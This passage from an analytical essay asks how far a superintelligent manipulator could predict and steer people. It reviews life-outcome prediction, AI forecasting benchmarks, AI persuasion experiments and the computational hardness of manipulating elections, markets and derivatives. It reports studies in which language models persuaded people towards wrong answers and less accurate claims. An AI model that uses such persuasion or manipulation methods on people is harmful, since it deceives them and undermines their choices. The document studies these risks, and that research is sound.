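A predictor that wants to outmanoeuvre people has no reason to publish its forecasts. People can't react directly to a secret forecast, but they may still react to what the predictor does. If a company predicts a supplier's lowest acceptable price and offers exactly that, it reveals its forecast, and the supplier may bluff next time.

Mutual prediction is also less of a problem for a much stronger predictor. The theorems on it concern perfectly rational players, which people are not. Nachbar's contrarian opponent shows that every prediction rule fails against someone, but the contrarian has to know the rule's forecast to do the opposite. A person who can't see the forecast or work it out can't reliably contradict it, though they might sometimes guess it, particularly if the predictor is itself predictable.

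Even the most capable predictor can still do no better than chance against a player who decides by a secret coin flip. The weaker automaton in Ben-Porath's model is nearly as safe unless its opponent is exponentially larger. Good encryption gives similar protection against any predictor that can't break it. But people have to use these methods deliberately, and randomising helps only in some games.

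In other cases, the theorems still allow a lot of useful prediction. A predictor can gain an advantage without the exact probabilities that Foster and Young's players were trying to learn, or a perfect copy of Bob. How much better than chance it could do against real people is an empirical question, but an advantage adds up over many contests, as it did for the Generals.io program. A predictor that guesses right only 55% of the time at matching pennies has about a 99.9% chance of being ahead after 1,000 rounds.

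## How well can human behaviour be predicted in practice?

How predictable people are varies widely with what is being predicted. Even with thousands of facts about a child's first nine years, the best models predict school grades at 15 only slightly better than guessing the average for every child. But a language model can predict fairly accurately which messages will change the most minds in a survey, without knowing which individuals will read them.

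### The noise ceiling

Suppose a hundred nine-year-olds give identical answers to every question in a survey. At 15, half of them have a grade average of 2.0 and half have 3.0. Since nothing in the survey separates the two halves, the best forecast for each child is 2.5, and it is always wrong by 0.5. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call this irreducible error. A model that forecasts 2.7 for these children adds some avoidable error, which they call learning error. If $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ the data and $f(X)$ the forecast, then the expected squared error is

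$$E[(Y - f(X))^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)] + E[(f(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2].$$

For the forecast of 2.7, that is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

Researchers often report accuracy as $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts capture. Predicting the average for everybody scores 0, and perfect forecasts score 1. The noise ceiling is the highest score that any predictor, even a superintelligence, could reach from the given data, however much computing power it had. This ceiling depends on the data collected and isn't a fixed limit on how predictable the children are. It would rise if the survey included one more question that distinguished between children who had given the same answers but had different outcomes.

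### Individual lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how American families would be doing when a child was 15 (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's first nine years. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, and had to predict them for the other half.

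The best $R^2$ was about 0.2 for the child's grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent's layoff. An $R^2$ of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than if one predicted the average for everyone. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one earlier measure of the outcome, did nearly as well as the winners. The teams used very different methods, but their forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

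*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable, so the choice of the six outcomes probably doesn't explain the earlier poor results. Even for the most predictable outcomes, the elaborate procedure usually did little better than an extremely simple one.

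Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why, choosing many whose children's grades the best algorithm had predicted badly. It had forecast a 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, who got a 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had been studying in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped him studying there, and his grades recovered. Another child did better than forecast partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was small. A survey could have asked about the neighbour's help, but no survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded where Charles would later study.

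Richer records improve predictions less than one might expect. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Contestants first used a detailed survey. A smaller group then used government registers of the whole population and a national supercomputer. The contest scored models by F1, which combines the share of births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen, and equals 1 if both shares are 100%.

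| | Survey | Registers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the training data | 987 | about 4 million |
| Births that the best model found | 66% | 64% |
| Predicted births that happened | 91% | 55% |
| Best F1 score | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 score of a demographic baseline | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The two F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the one trained on four million cases still did no better. Survey respondents had reported whether and when they intended to have children, and a model using only that information scored 0.64.

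To estimate the ceiling on predictive accuracy, the researchers simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and chance determined who had a child. Chance covered how quickly couples conceived, whether pregnancies survived, and whether contraception failed. The best real models fall well short of this ceiling, so missing data, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance must explain the gap.

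Some facts about a person are much easier to predict than others. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models using essays written in childhood by members of a British cohort born in 1958 predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. These essays directly show some of the abilities the models have to estimate, but they don't reveal events such as a future layoff.

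Language models may also make better use of a person's history. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes one that outperformed traditional models on 18 tasks using data on about 65,000 people. In the Dutch contest, however, a language model and a transformer trained on sequences of life events each scored 0.57, slightly below an ordinary ensemble of decision trees.

### Single choices

In laboratory experiments, unexpected events have much less time to affect what people choose. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a language model they made by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. About 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices in those experiments. The researchers then tested how much probability Centaur assigned to the choices of people who weren't in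 the training data.

Centaur's average penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to what the person actually did, while Llama gave about 56% and the specialised models about 57%. Centaur is better, but a lot of uncertainty remains about each choice. Its predictions also use the person's earlier choices in the experiment, which a rival might not know.

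Much of the criticism concerns whether Centaur explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a model thinks as they do. A manipulator wouldn't care about either objection, but it would matter to them that Centaur behaves differently from people when it has to generate a whole sequence of choices by itself, as Namazova and colleagues found in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025). A model that is good at guessing someone's next move can still be bad at planning many moves ahead.

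Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games for *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025). Each game was small enough to write as a table like the one for the penalty kick. A neural network predicted people's choices in new games more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour did. People's ability to find a best response and to reason about the other player varied with the complexity of the game.

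The network predicted what share of people would choose each action. If it correctly predicts that 70% will choose the top row, someone who bets on the top row for every player will still be wrong 30% of the time. The study also covered first encounters, in which players had no chance to notice that someone was exploiting them.

### Simulated people

Several groups have tried to model individual people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's own about 69% of the time.

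When the real participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the simulations' raw accuracy by this figure and reported an accuracy of 85%. Simulations based only on demographic facts reached 71% on the same scale, so the interviews helped. The interviews were less useful for predicting behaviour in economic games, where the correlation, adjusted in a similar way, was 0.66.

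Asking people the same question twice is a handy way to estimate a noise ceiling, but the estimate can be too low. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 90% of the time, at random. Two of their answers will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, but a predictor that always guesses yes will be right 90% of the time.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports much weaker results. The study built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation was about 0.2. The twins were only modestly more accurate than a language model given no information about the individual, and their answers varied less than people's do.

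The two projects used different data and questions, but part of the contrast comes from the metric. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a model that predicts "agree" for everyone is 80% accurate, but it can't tell any two people apart. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that on personality questionnaires, models given a person's writing often stayed close to the population average, which kept their errors low but captured little about the individual. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits.

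A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation between people. If the scores follow a bell curve, a predictor can correctly pick which of two people will score higher about 56% of the time. This is too weak to rely on in a single negotiation, but it would be worth money to an advertiser choosing whom to contact from a list of a million.

### Average effects

A message's effect on a crowd can be predictable even if its effect on each member is not. Suppose an advertisement raises support for a policy by 3 points on a 100-point scale, while individual answers typically differ from the average by 25 points. In an experiment with 2,000 people who see the advertisement and 2,000 who don't, individual differences mostly cancel out, so chance typically shifts the difference between the groups' averages by only about 0.8 points.

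In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested how well a language model could forecast such differences. They gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and more than 100,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 each experiment's materials and had it answer as people with various demographic profiles might. They used the differences between its average answers in each condition as its forecasts.

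GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were more accurate than those of ordinary people. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when its training data ended, so the accuracy wasn't just due to memorised results. GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of effects. Picking the best of twenty similar messages is also harder than telling a strong one from a useless one, and the correlation was much lower in a further set of large studies that compared many ways of achieving one goal, though GPT-4 still roughly matched experts.

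Averages can be unpredictable too. Individual quirks cancel out, but the effect of a scandal that moves a million voters in the same direction doesn't, and surveying more voters beforehand wouldn't have revealed it.

### World events

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of forecasting politics, economics and other world events. Researchers first identified them in a large American tournament in the early 2010s. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its basic measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. An 80% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

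The best language model's score improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in the year to October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. That left it 0.017 behind the superforecasters, and the institute expected the gap to close around November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* already listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters.

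Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their views. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasting and so has an interest in the answer. The institute itself warned that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

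Good Judgment also suspects that the leading systems copy prediction markets. Half the questions on ForecastBench come from such markets and similar platforms, and the forecasters can see a price or crowd forecast from ten days before their own forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, worked out what copying that number would score on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50:

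| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
| --- | --- |
| The benchmark's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

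The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a cleaner comparison. Each season, its ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answer new questions, and the bots do not see their answers. The score below compares the combined forecast of the ten best bots with the Pros' combined forecast. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

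| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from zero. In the summer, four individual Pros still beat every individual bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

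AI forecasters have therefore roughly caught up with the best people on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes slightly further and says they equal or beat top humans, but are still weak on conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens. AI systems did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters at them. Anyone who wants to steer events needs conditional forecasts, because they have to know what will happen if they act and if they don't.

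Human and AI forecasters at parity can also both be poor at predicting some subjects. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems that year, which it then did.

### Persuasion without prediction

Detailed knowledge of the person made little difference in the largest persuasion experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Participants had a conversation with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared these participants' views, on a 100-point scale, with those of people who hadn't had such a conversation.

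Telling the model about the participant, or training it to personalise its arguments, added less than half a point on average. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it the right instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instructions told the model to fill its messages with facts and evidence. The setup that combined the most effective methods moved people by about 16 points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

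*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects during real election campaigns. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

Personal information mattered more in a smaller study by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). In online debates with 900 participants, GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than a human opponent only when it knew facts such as the other person's age and politics. The estimate of its advantage was very uncertain, though, and the far larger British experiments are better evidence of how much personalisation helps on average.

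These models used arguments that work on many people, and participants told them their remaining objections during the conversation, so none of the models had to predict in advance what a participant would do. But the participants were paid volunteers who reported their opinions after hearing only one side. In a real campaign, people can leave the conversation, and the opposing party can use the same model.

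### What a manipulator has to predict

Forecasts are generally less accurate for more distant events. Suppose a politician's support rises or falls by one point each week, at random. A forecast that it will stay the same is typically off by 1 point after a week, 5 points after 25 weeks and nearly 18 points after six years. Lundberg and colleagues expect life outcomes to be more predictable over very short horizons, such as a day, or when an earlier value of the outcome predicts the later one well. *As good as it gets* also lists distant events among the hardest to forecast.

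Someone trying to win an election mostly needs to predict average effects over a few weeks, which is among the easier kinds of prediction. A fraudster needs only a few of many targets to respond, and can send everyone the same message and see who answers. Getting one specific minister to sign a particular treaty is harder, because only that minister's signature will do. Even then, the manipulator can make an offer, watch the reaction and try something else, so it doesn't have to predict the whole negotiation.

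Long-range predictions about individuals are the least accurate kind, but manipulators rarely depend on them because they can usually correct their plans along the way. An exception is grooming a teenager to hold a key office in thirty years, but a manipulator would do better to wait and approach whoever gets the job.

Influence over average behaviour still falls short of strategic dominance. A campaign that moves opinion by 10 points can swing a close election, but it can't be sure of persuading any particular voter, and it may fail if the other side is equally persuasive.

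### Are people already near the ceiling?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people already forecast and persuade nearly as well as irreducible error allows. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

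The forecasting results don't refute this, because the bots have only matched a team of Pros, which is the kind of opponent Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. If people are near the ceiling, AI should now stall at about their level. The small change between the spring and summer of 2026 fits that prediction, but two seasons of scores are too noisy to rule out steady improvement.

The ceiling may not be so close. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says he thinks AI systems are near top human performance but not near their own limit. A year earlier, he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people. Some of the systems' flaws are mundane, such as failing to open certain web pages. He also describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's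 travel plans, and says that such systems do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

Irreducible error depends on the data, as with the hundred nine-year-olds. A team of people may be close to the best accuracy possible from the documents they have time to read. A system that reads a thousand times as many can do better, but only to the extent that the extra documents contain useful information. For some questions they won't. The date of a sudden coup, for example, may not be in any document.

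The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor, although few studies test their exact claim. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) comes closest. People took a quiz for money while a persuader, either a person who could earn a bonus or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them to a particular answer. They followed Claude about 8 percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders. Claude was also better at steering them to wrong answers, which reduced their earnings.

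The stakes were tiny and the human persuaders weren't trained professionals, so Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that persuading someone about a quiz question is very different from persuading them to risk their life savings. But if ordinary persuasion were near a ceiling, a little extra training shouldn't have made models up to 51% more persuasive in the British experiments. The ceiling claim is plausible for elections, doubtful for changing opinions, and largely untested for getting people to do things that seriously harm them.

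### Data or computation?

Larger models and longer searches don't predict life outcomes much better from the same data, which suggests that computing power isn't the main obstacle. In Cantrell and colleagues' study, thousands of models per outcome barely improved on a simple benchmark. In the Dutch contest, the best register model gained little from training on more than about 100,000 people, and Sivak and colleagues got no better results by combining the top models.

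More data doesn't always help either. Lundberg and colleagues note that extra cases reduce learning error but not irreducible error, while extra variables reduce irreducible error but make learning harder. If each of the Challenge's 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be $2^{12942}$ possible kinds of family, so almost every family would be the only one of its kind. Prediction therefore depends on assumptions about which differences matter. A more intelligent predictor might make better assumptions, which would partly make up for a shortage of cases, but it would still lack facts that nobody recorded and information about events that haven't happened yet.

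Forecasting world events depends on both information and computation. ForecastBench's own baseline models were almost useless on market questions without the market price, and giving them the price improved their scores by about 16 points. But newer systems overtook older ones largely by making better use of information that was already public. Reading and combining thousands of documents takes a lot of computation, but it isn't intractable in the sense of the hardness theorems.

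None of these studies found a case where prediction failed because the calculation was too hard, which is what stops an eavesdropper from learning an encryption key from examples. The failures come mostly from missing facts, too few comparable cases and chance. A superintelligence would share these limits at first, but it could collect more data, for instance by interviewing people, as Park and colleagues' AI did, or by testing messages on millions of users. Restricting access to personal data, as Ismail suggests, would therefore probably do more than computational hardness to keep individuals unpredictable, but it would do much less against mass persuasion, which needs little personal data.

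## Does complexity protect elections, markets and contracts from manipulation?

Someone may be able to manipulate an election by exploiting the way it counts votes, even if they can't change voters' minds. Researchers have asked whether computational hardness prevents manipulation in elections, financial markets and contracts. It seems to give elections little protection, and in some contracts it helps the manipulator.

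### A manipulated election

Ireland elects its president by single transferable vote, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. Each voter ranks the candidates. If nobody has more than half of the first choices, the candidate with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next choice on it. This continues until someone has a majority.

Suppose 20 people vote in this way. Nine rank the candidates A, B, C, six rank them B, A, C, and five rank them C, B, A. If two candidates tie for last place, the one who comes first in the alphabet drops out. With honest votes, B wins. But one of A's supporters can get A elected by voting C, A, B instead:

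| | Everyone votes honestly | One A supporter ranks C first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choices | A 9, B 6, C 5 | A 8, B 6, C 6 |
| Drops out | C | B |
| Final round | B 11, A 9 | A 14, C 6 |

The voter helps A by ranking A lower, because A can beat C in the final round but can't beat B. The voter needs good information about the other votes, because if three of A's supporters tried this at once, A would tie with B for last place and drop out, and B would win after all.

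In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences under any voting rule that doesn't use chance, allows at least three candidates to win, and doesn't let a single voter dictate the result.

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) gives a proof that helps to explain why. It shows that if nobody could ever gain by misreporting, moving C up or down in people's rankings could never switch the winner from A to B. The rule would in effect have to compare the candidates two at a time, and such comparisons can go in a circle. If a third of voters rank the candidates A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A theorem by the economist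 Kenneth Arrow implies that, if all three candidates can win, only a dictatorship always avoids such circles.

### Hardness as a defence

In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) suggested that, despite the theorem, a voting rule might be safe in practice if voters couldn't work out how to manipulate it. Like encryption, the rule should be easy to use but hard to exploit.

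Many common rules fail this test, even though the manipulator may have a huge number of possible ballots. The manipulator can simply rank the favourite first, then fill each lower place with any candidate who can go there without overtaking the favourite. If no candidate fits, the favourite can't win. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this method works for several rules in which candidates score points, including the ordinary rule that the candidate with the most first choices wins.

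It doesn't work for second-order Copeland, a voting rule used in some versions to break ties in chess tournaments. Candidates get a point for each opponent they beat in a head-to-head majority vote. If two candidates tie, the winner is the one whose defeated opponents have more points in total. Ranking one candidate above another can therefore improve a third candidate's score.

Bartholdi and colleagues used this effect to turn a version of 3-SAT, a puzzle about satisfying logical conditions, into an election. Each yes-or-no variable becomes a pair of candidates who are tied head to head, and the manipulator's ballot breaks every tie. Each condition becomes a rival to the manipulator's favourite, and that rival catches up if three particular candidates all win their tied contests. To keep every rival behind, the manipulator has to break the ties so that, for each rival, at least one of the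 three candidates loses. That means solving the puzzle, so manipulating the election is NP-complete.

Two years later, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for single transferable vote, which is much more widely used. The problem is NP-complete even for one voter who knows how everybody else has voted. Conitzer and Walsh report in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that some other rules are easy for one voter to manipulate but hard for two who want to coordinate.

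Manipulation can be hard even with only three candidates, if some voters have more votes than others. Suppose shareholders each cast all their votes against one of three candidates, and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins. A's allies have 200 votes in total, and the other shareholders have already cast 99 votes, all against A. For A to win, B and C must each get at least 100 votes against, so the allies have to split into two groups with exactly 100 votes each. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split evenly is NP-complete. But as Conitzer and Walsh note, a standard method finds the answer quickly unless the numbers are enormous.

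### Why the defence is weak

The hardness proofs for ordinary votes assume that the number of candidates can grow without limit. With five candidates, a voter has only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 full rankings to try, and a computer can quickly recount the election with each one. With 20 candidates there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ rankings, but for single transferable vote, Vincent Conitzer found a method that avoids trying them all. Its running time grows like $1.62^m$ with $m$ candidates, which is only about 15,500 when $m = 20$.

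Even that estimate overstates the work needed to manipulate typical elections. Walsh (2009), in *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote*, tested an improved version of the method on millions of simulated elections with up to 128 candidates. Some used random votes, and others used samples of real ones, such as the rankings that ten teams of scientists used to choose a path for a NASA spacecraft. The program always took at most a few minutes, and usually seconds, to find a successful manipulation or prove that none existed. With random votes, each extra candidate lengthened the search by about 0.8% rather than 62%. Searches took longest in elections with many voters and many candidates, where a single vote hardly ever changes the result.

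Conitzer and Sandholm's *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* gives a reason to doubt that some other rule would be hard to manipulate in most cases. Their method works with any rule whose winner is easy to compute. The manipulator first tries any ballot and sees who wins. Then, for each of the other candidates, the manipulator tries a ballot with that candidate first and the original winner last. With 20 candidates, this takes at most 20 counts of the votes.

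The method always succeeds if the manipulator can choose the winner from exactly two candidates and a mild condition holds, roughly that ranking a candidate first and the current winner last is a good way to help that candidate. In experiments with common rules, most elections that could be manipulated met both requirements. The small election above fails the second, since ranking A first and B last leaves B the winner, but the method still succeeds there because the third ballot it tries, C, A, B, elects A. Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that hardness is a "leaky barrier" at best.

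A series of theorems reaches a similar conclusion without relying on any particular search method. Friedgut and colleagues studied three-candidate elections in which every combination of votes is equally likely. They proved that if a random voter switches to a random ballot, the chance that this voter benefits is at least a constant times $ε^6/n$. Here $n$ is the number of voters, and $ε$ measures how far the voting rule is from being a dictatorship or a rule that only ever elects two of the candidates. In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) extended this result to four or more candidates for rules that treat all candidates alike, and concluded that hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

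Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the requirement to treat candidates alike. With $k$ candidates, they proved that the share of vote combinations in which somebody can manipulate is at least

$$\frac{ε^{15}}{10^{39}\, n^{67}\, k^{166}},$$

where $ε$ is now the share of results one would have to change to make the rule impossible to manipulate. This matters in theory because it shrinks only polynomially as elections grow. But for 100 voters, five candidates and $ε = 0.1$, it is about $10^{-304}$, which tells us nothing about a real election. Mossel and Rácz say that they didn't try to find the best possible figure. The theorems also assume uniformly random votes, whereas real voters tend to form parties and factions. Friedgut and colleagues add that it may be only a few voters who can manipulate efficiently. I find Walsh's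 experiments the more convincing evidence.

Evidence from real elections supports the same conclusion. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) examines 110 ranked-choice contests in New York City, Alaska and Portland. For each losing candidate with a realistic chance, it looks for the smallest set of extra ballots that would have made them win. The problem is intractable in general, but a program can solve it by first removing candidates too weak to affect the result. For every candidate who needed extra ballots equal to less than 20% of the vote, adding ballots for that candidate was enough to win with the fewest ballots. More elaborate plans, such as helping a weak opponent, didn't lower the number. The study covers added ballots and not misreported preferences, so it doesn't rule out the trick in the small election.

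Large elections are hard to manipulate mostly because of their size. In New York's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor, Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 7,197 votes in the final round. To change that result, a manipulator would have had to coordinate thousands of voters, and persuading them to support Garcia would have been simpler than explaining how to vote strategically.

Some rules prevent manipulation without relying on many participants or computational hardness. Suppose five committee members want tax rates of 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the rule is to choose the middle one. The member who wants 30% could claim to want 90%, but the result would still be 20%. Claiming to want less than 20% would move the result further from 30%. Nobody can gain by lying, whatever their abilities, so the protection resembles the minimax guarantee. However, it works only when the options lie along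 a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite.

### Are markets efficient only if P equals NP?

A market is efficient in the weak sense if current prices already reflect everything traders could learn from past prices, so studying price charts would not help them predict prices. Maymin (2010), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, argues that weak efficiency would require traders to solve intractable problems.

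Suppose we record whether a share went up or down on each of $n$ days. On each day, a trader could have bought it, bet against it or stayed out, so there are $3^n$ possible sequences of trades. Checking whether one sequence made money takes a single pass through the data, but the number of sequences soon exceeds what all the world's computers could check. If P equals NP, traders could find every profitable pattern quickly, and their trading would make those patterns disappear. If P does not equal NP, more patterns should remain undiscovered as the price history grows. Maymin also argues the converse, that efficient markets would imply P equals NP, by describing orders that encode an NP-complete problem, which an efficient market would have to solve.

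One of the $3^n$ sequences is always perfect in hindsight, so Maymin requires a strategy to follow a fixed rule based on the last $t$ price changes. With $t = 3$ there are eight patterns of ups and downs, and 256 ways to choose which of them are signals to buy. But a trader can consider each pattern separately and buy after those that have usually preceded a rise, which takes only eight decisions. As with matching graduates to hospitals, a large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make the problem hard. It is hard only if something links the decisions, such as a limited budget.

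The argument also uses a very strict definition of efficiency. P ≠ NP would mean that no fast method finds the best strategy in every possible price history, but real histories may not be among the hard ones. Maymin replies that average cases don't matter because even if 99% of strategies fail, traders would badly want to find the 1% that work. They would, but few economists would call a market inefficient because of one tiny undiscovered pattern.

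A shortage of data is probably a bigger obstacle than a shortage of computing power. There are about a billion possible patterns of ups and downs over 30 days, but a century of daily prices covers only about 25,000 trading days. Almost none of these patterns will have occurred twice, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal which of them predict anything.

If profitable patterns are hard to find, whoever searches best has an advantage. Maymin expects traders who find such patterns to profit until the patterns become widely known, and cites research showing that they tend to weaken after publication. Even with a thousand times more computing power, a search through all $3^n$ sequences could cover sequences only about six days longer. A superintelligence would be more likely to profit from better ideas about where to look and from combining prices with other information. Its own trades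 would limit its profits, though, because large purchases push prices up.

### Does hardness prevent collusion?

Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP*, makes a companion argument that hardness protects consumers. Firms that agree to keep prices high have to make sure nobody cheats. If a firm's sales fall, a rival may have broken the agreement, or customers may just be buying less. Maymin proves that telling these two causes apart can be NP-hard. Firms that can't tell can't credibly threaten to punish cheats, so the agreement collapses. On this view, AI will make collusion easier by giving firms more computing power.

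The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. P ≠ NP isn't enough to prove it, so Maymin also assumes that no fast method can detect cheating noticeably better than guessing in the situations a market actually produces. The hard cases in the proof are also odd, because the firms have agreed on one fixed price whatever the demand and each can see what the others charge, so they could catch a cheat by looking at the price.

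Maymin cites experiments in which pricing algorithms and language models learned to keep prices high without being told to collude. These experiments support the prediction that AI encourages collusion, but not the explanation for it, because simple learning programs kept prices high in small simulated markets where the calculations were never intractable.

### Hiding bad assets in a contract

A buyer who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will offer less for all of them, and owners of good cars may then refuse to sell. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the American slang for a bad car. Financial derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on other assets such as mortgages, are supposed to reduce it. A seller can keep the part of the assets' income whose value depends most on what only the seller knows, and sell the safer part.

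*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) shows that derivatives can instead make the problem worse. Suppose a bank has 1,000 types of mortgage and creates 1,000 derivatives, each based on 100 of the types. Everyone knows that 100 of the 1,000 types are lemons that will default, but only the bank knows which. Each derivative pays $1 million unless at least 20 of its 100 types are lemons.

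If the bank chooses the types at random, a derivative will contain about ten lemons on average, and only one or two of the thousand will reach 20. Buyers should therefore be willing to pay nearly $1 million for each. But the bank can secretly put 20 lemons into each of 50 derivatives and slightly fewer than usual into the rest. Those 50 will pay nothing, and the buyers will lose about $50 million.

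To detect this beforehand, a buyer could draw a network with a line from each derivative to each mortgage type it contains. The network would contain a group of 50 derivatives and 100 types with unusually many lines between them. The buyer couldn't check every possible group, because there are about $6 \times 10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 types out of 1,000, and many small clusters appear in random networks by chance. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2010), a talk on the research, relates pricing such derivatives to finding the densest part of a network, a well-studied intractable problem.

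This result is more relevant to practice than the one about voting because, as Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* points out, it doesn't rest on worst-case hardness. It assumes that dense groups are hard to find when someone has hidden them in a random network, which is the situation the buyers face. The assumption is unproven, but it concerns typical cases.

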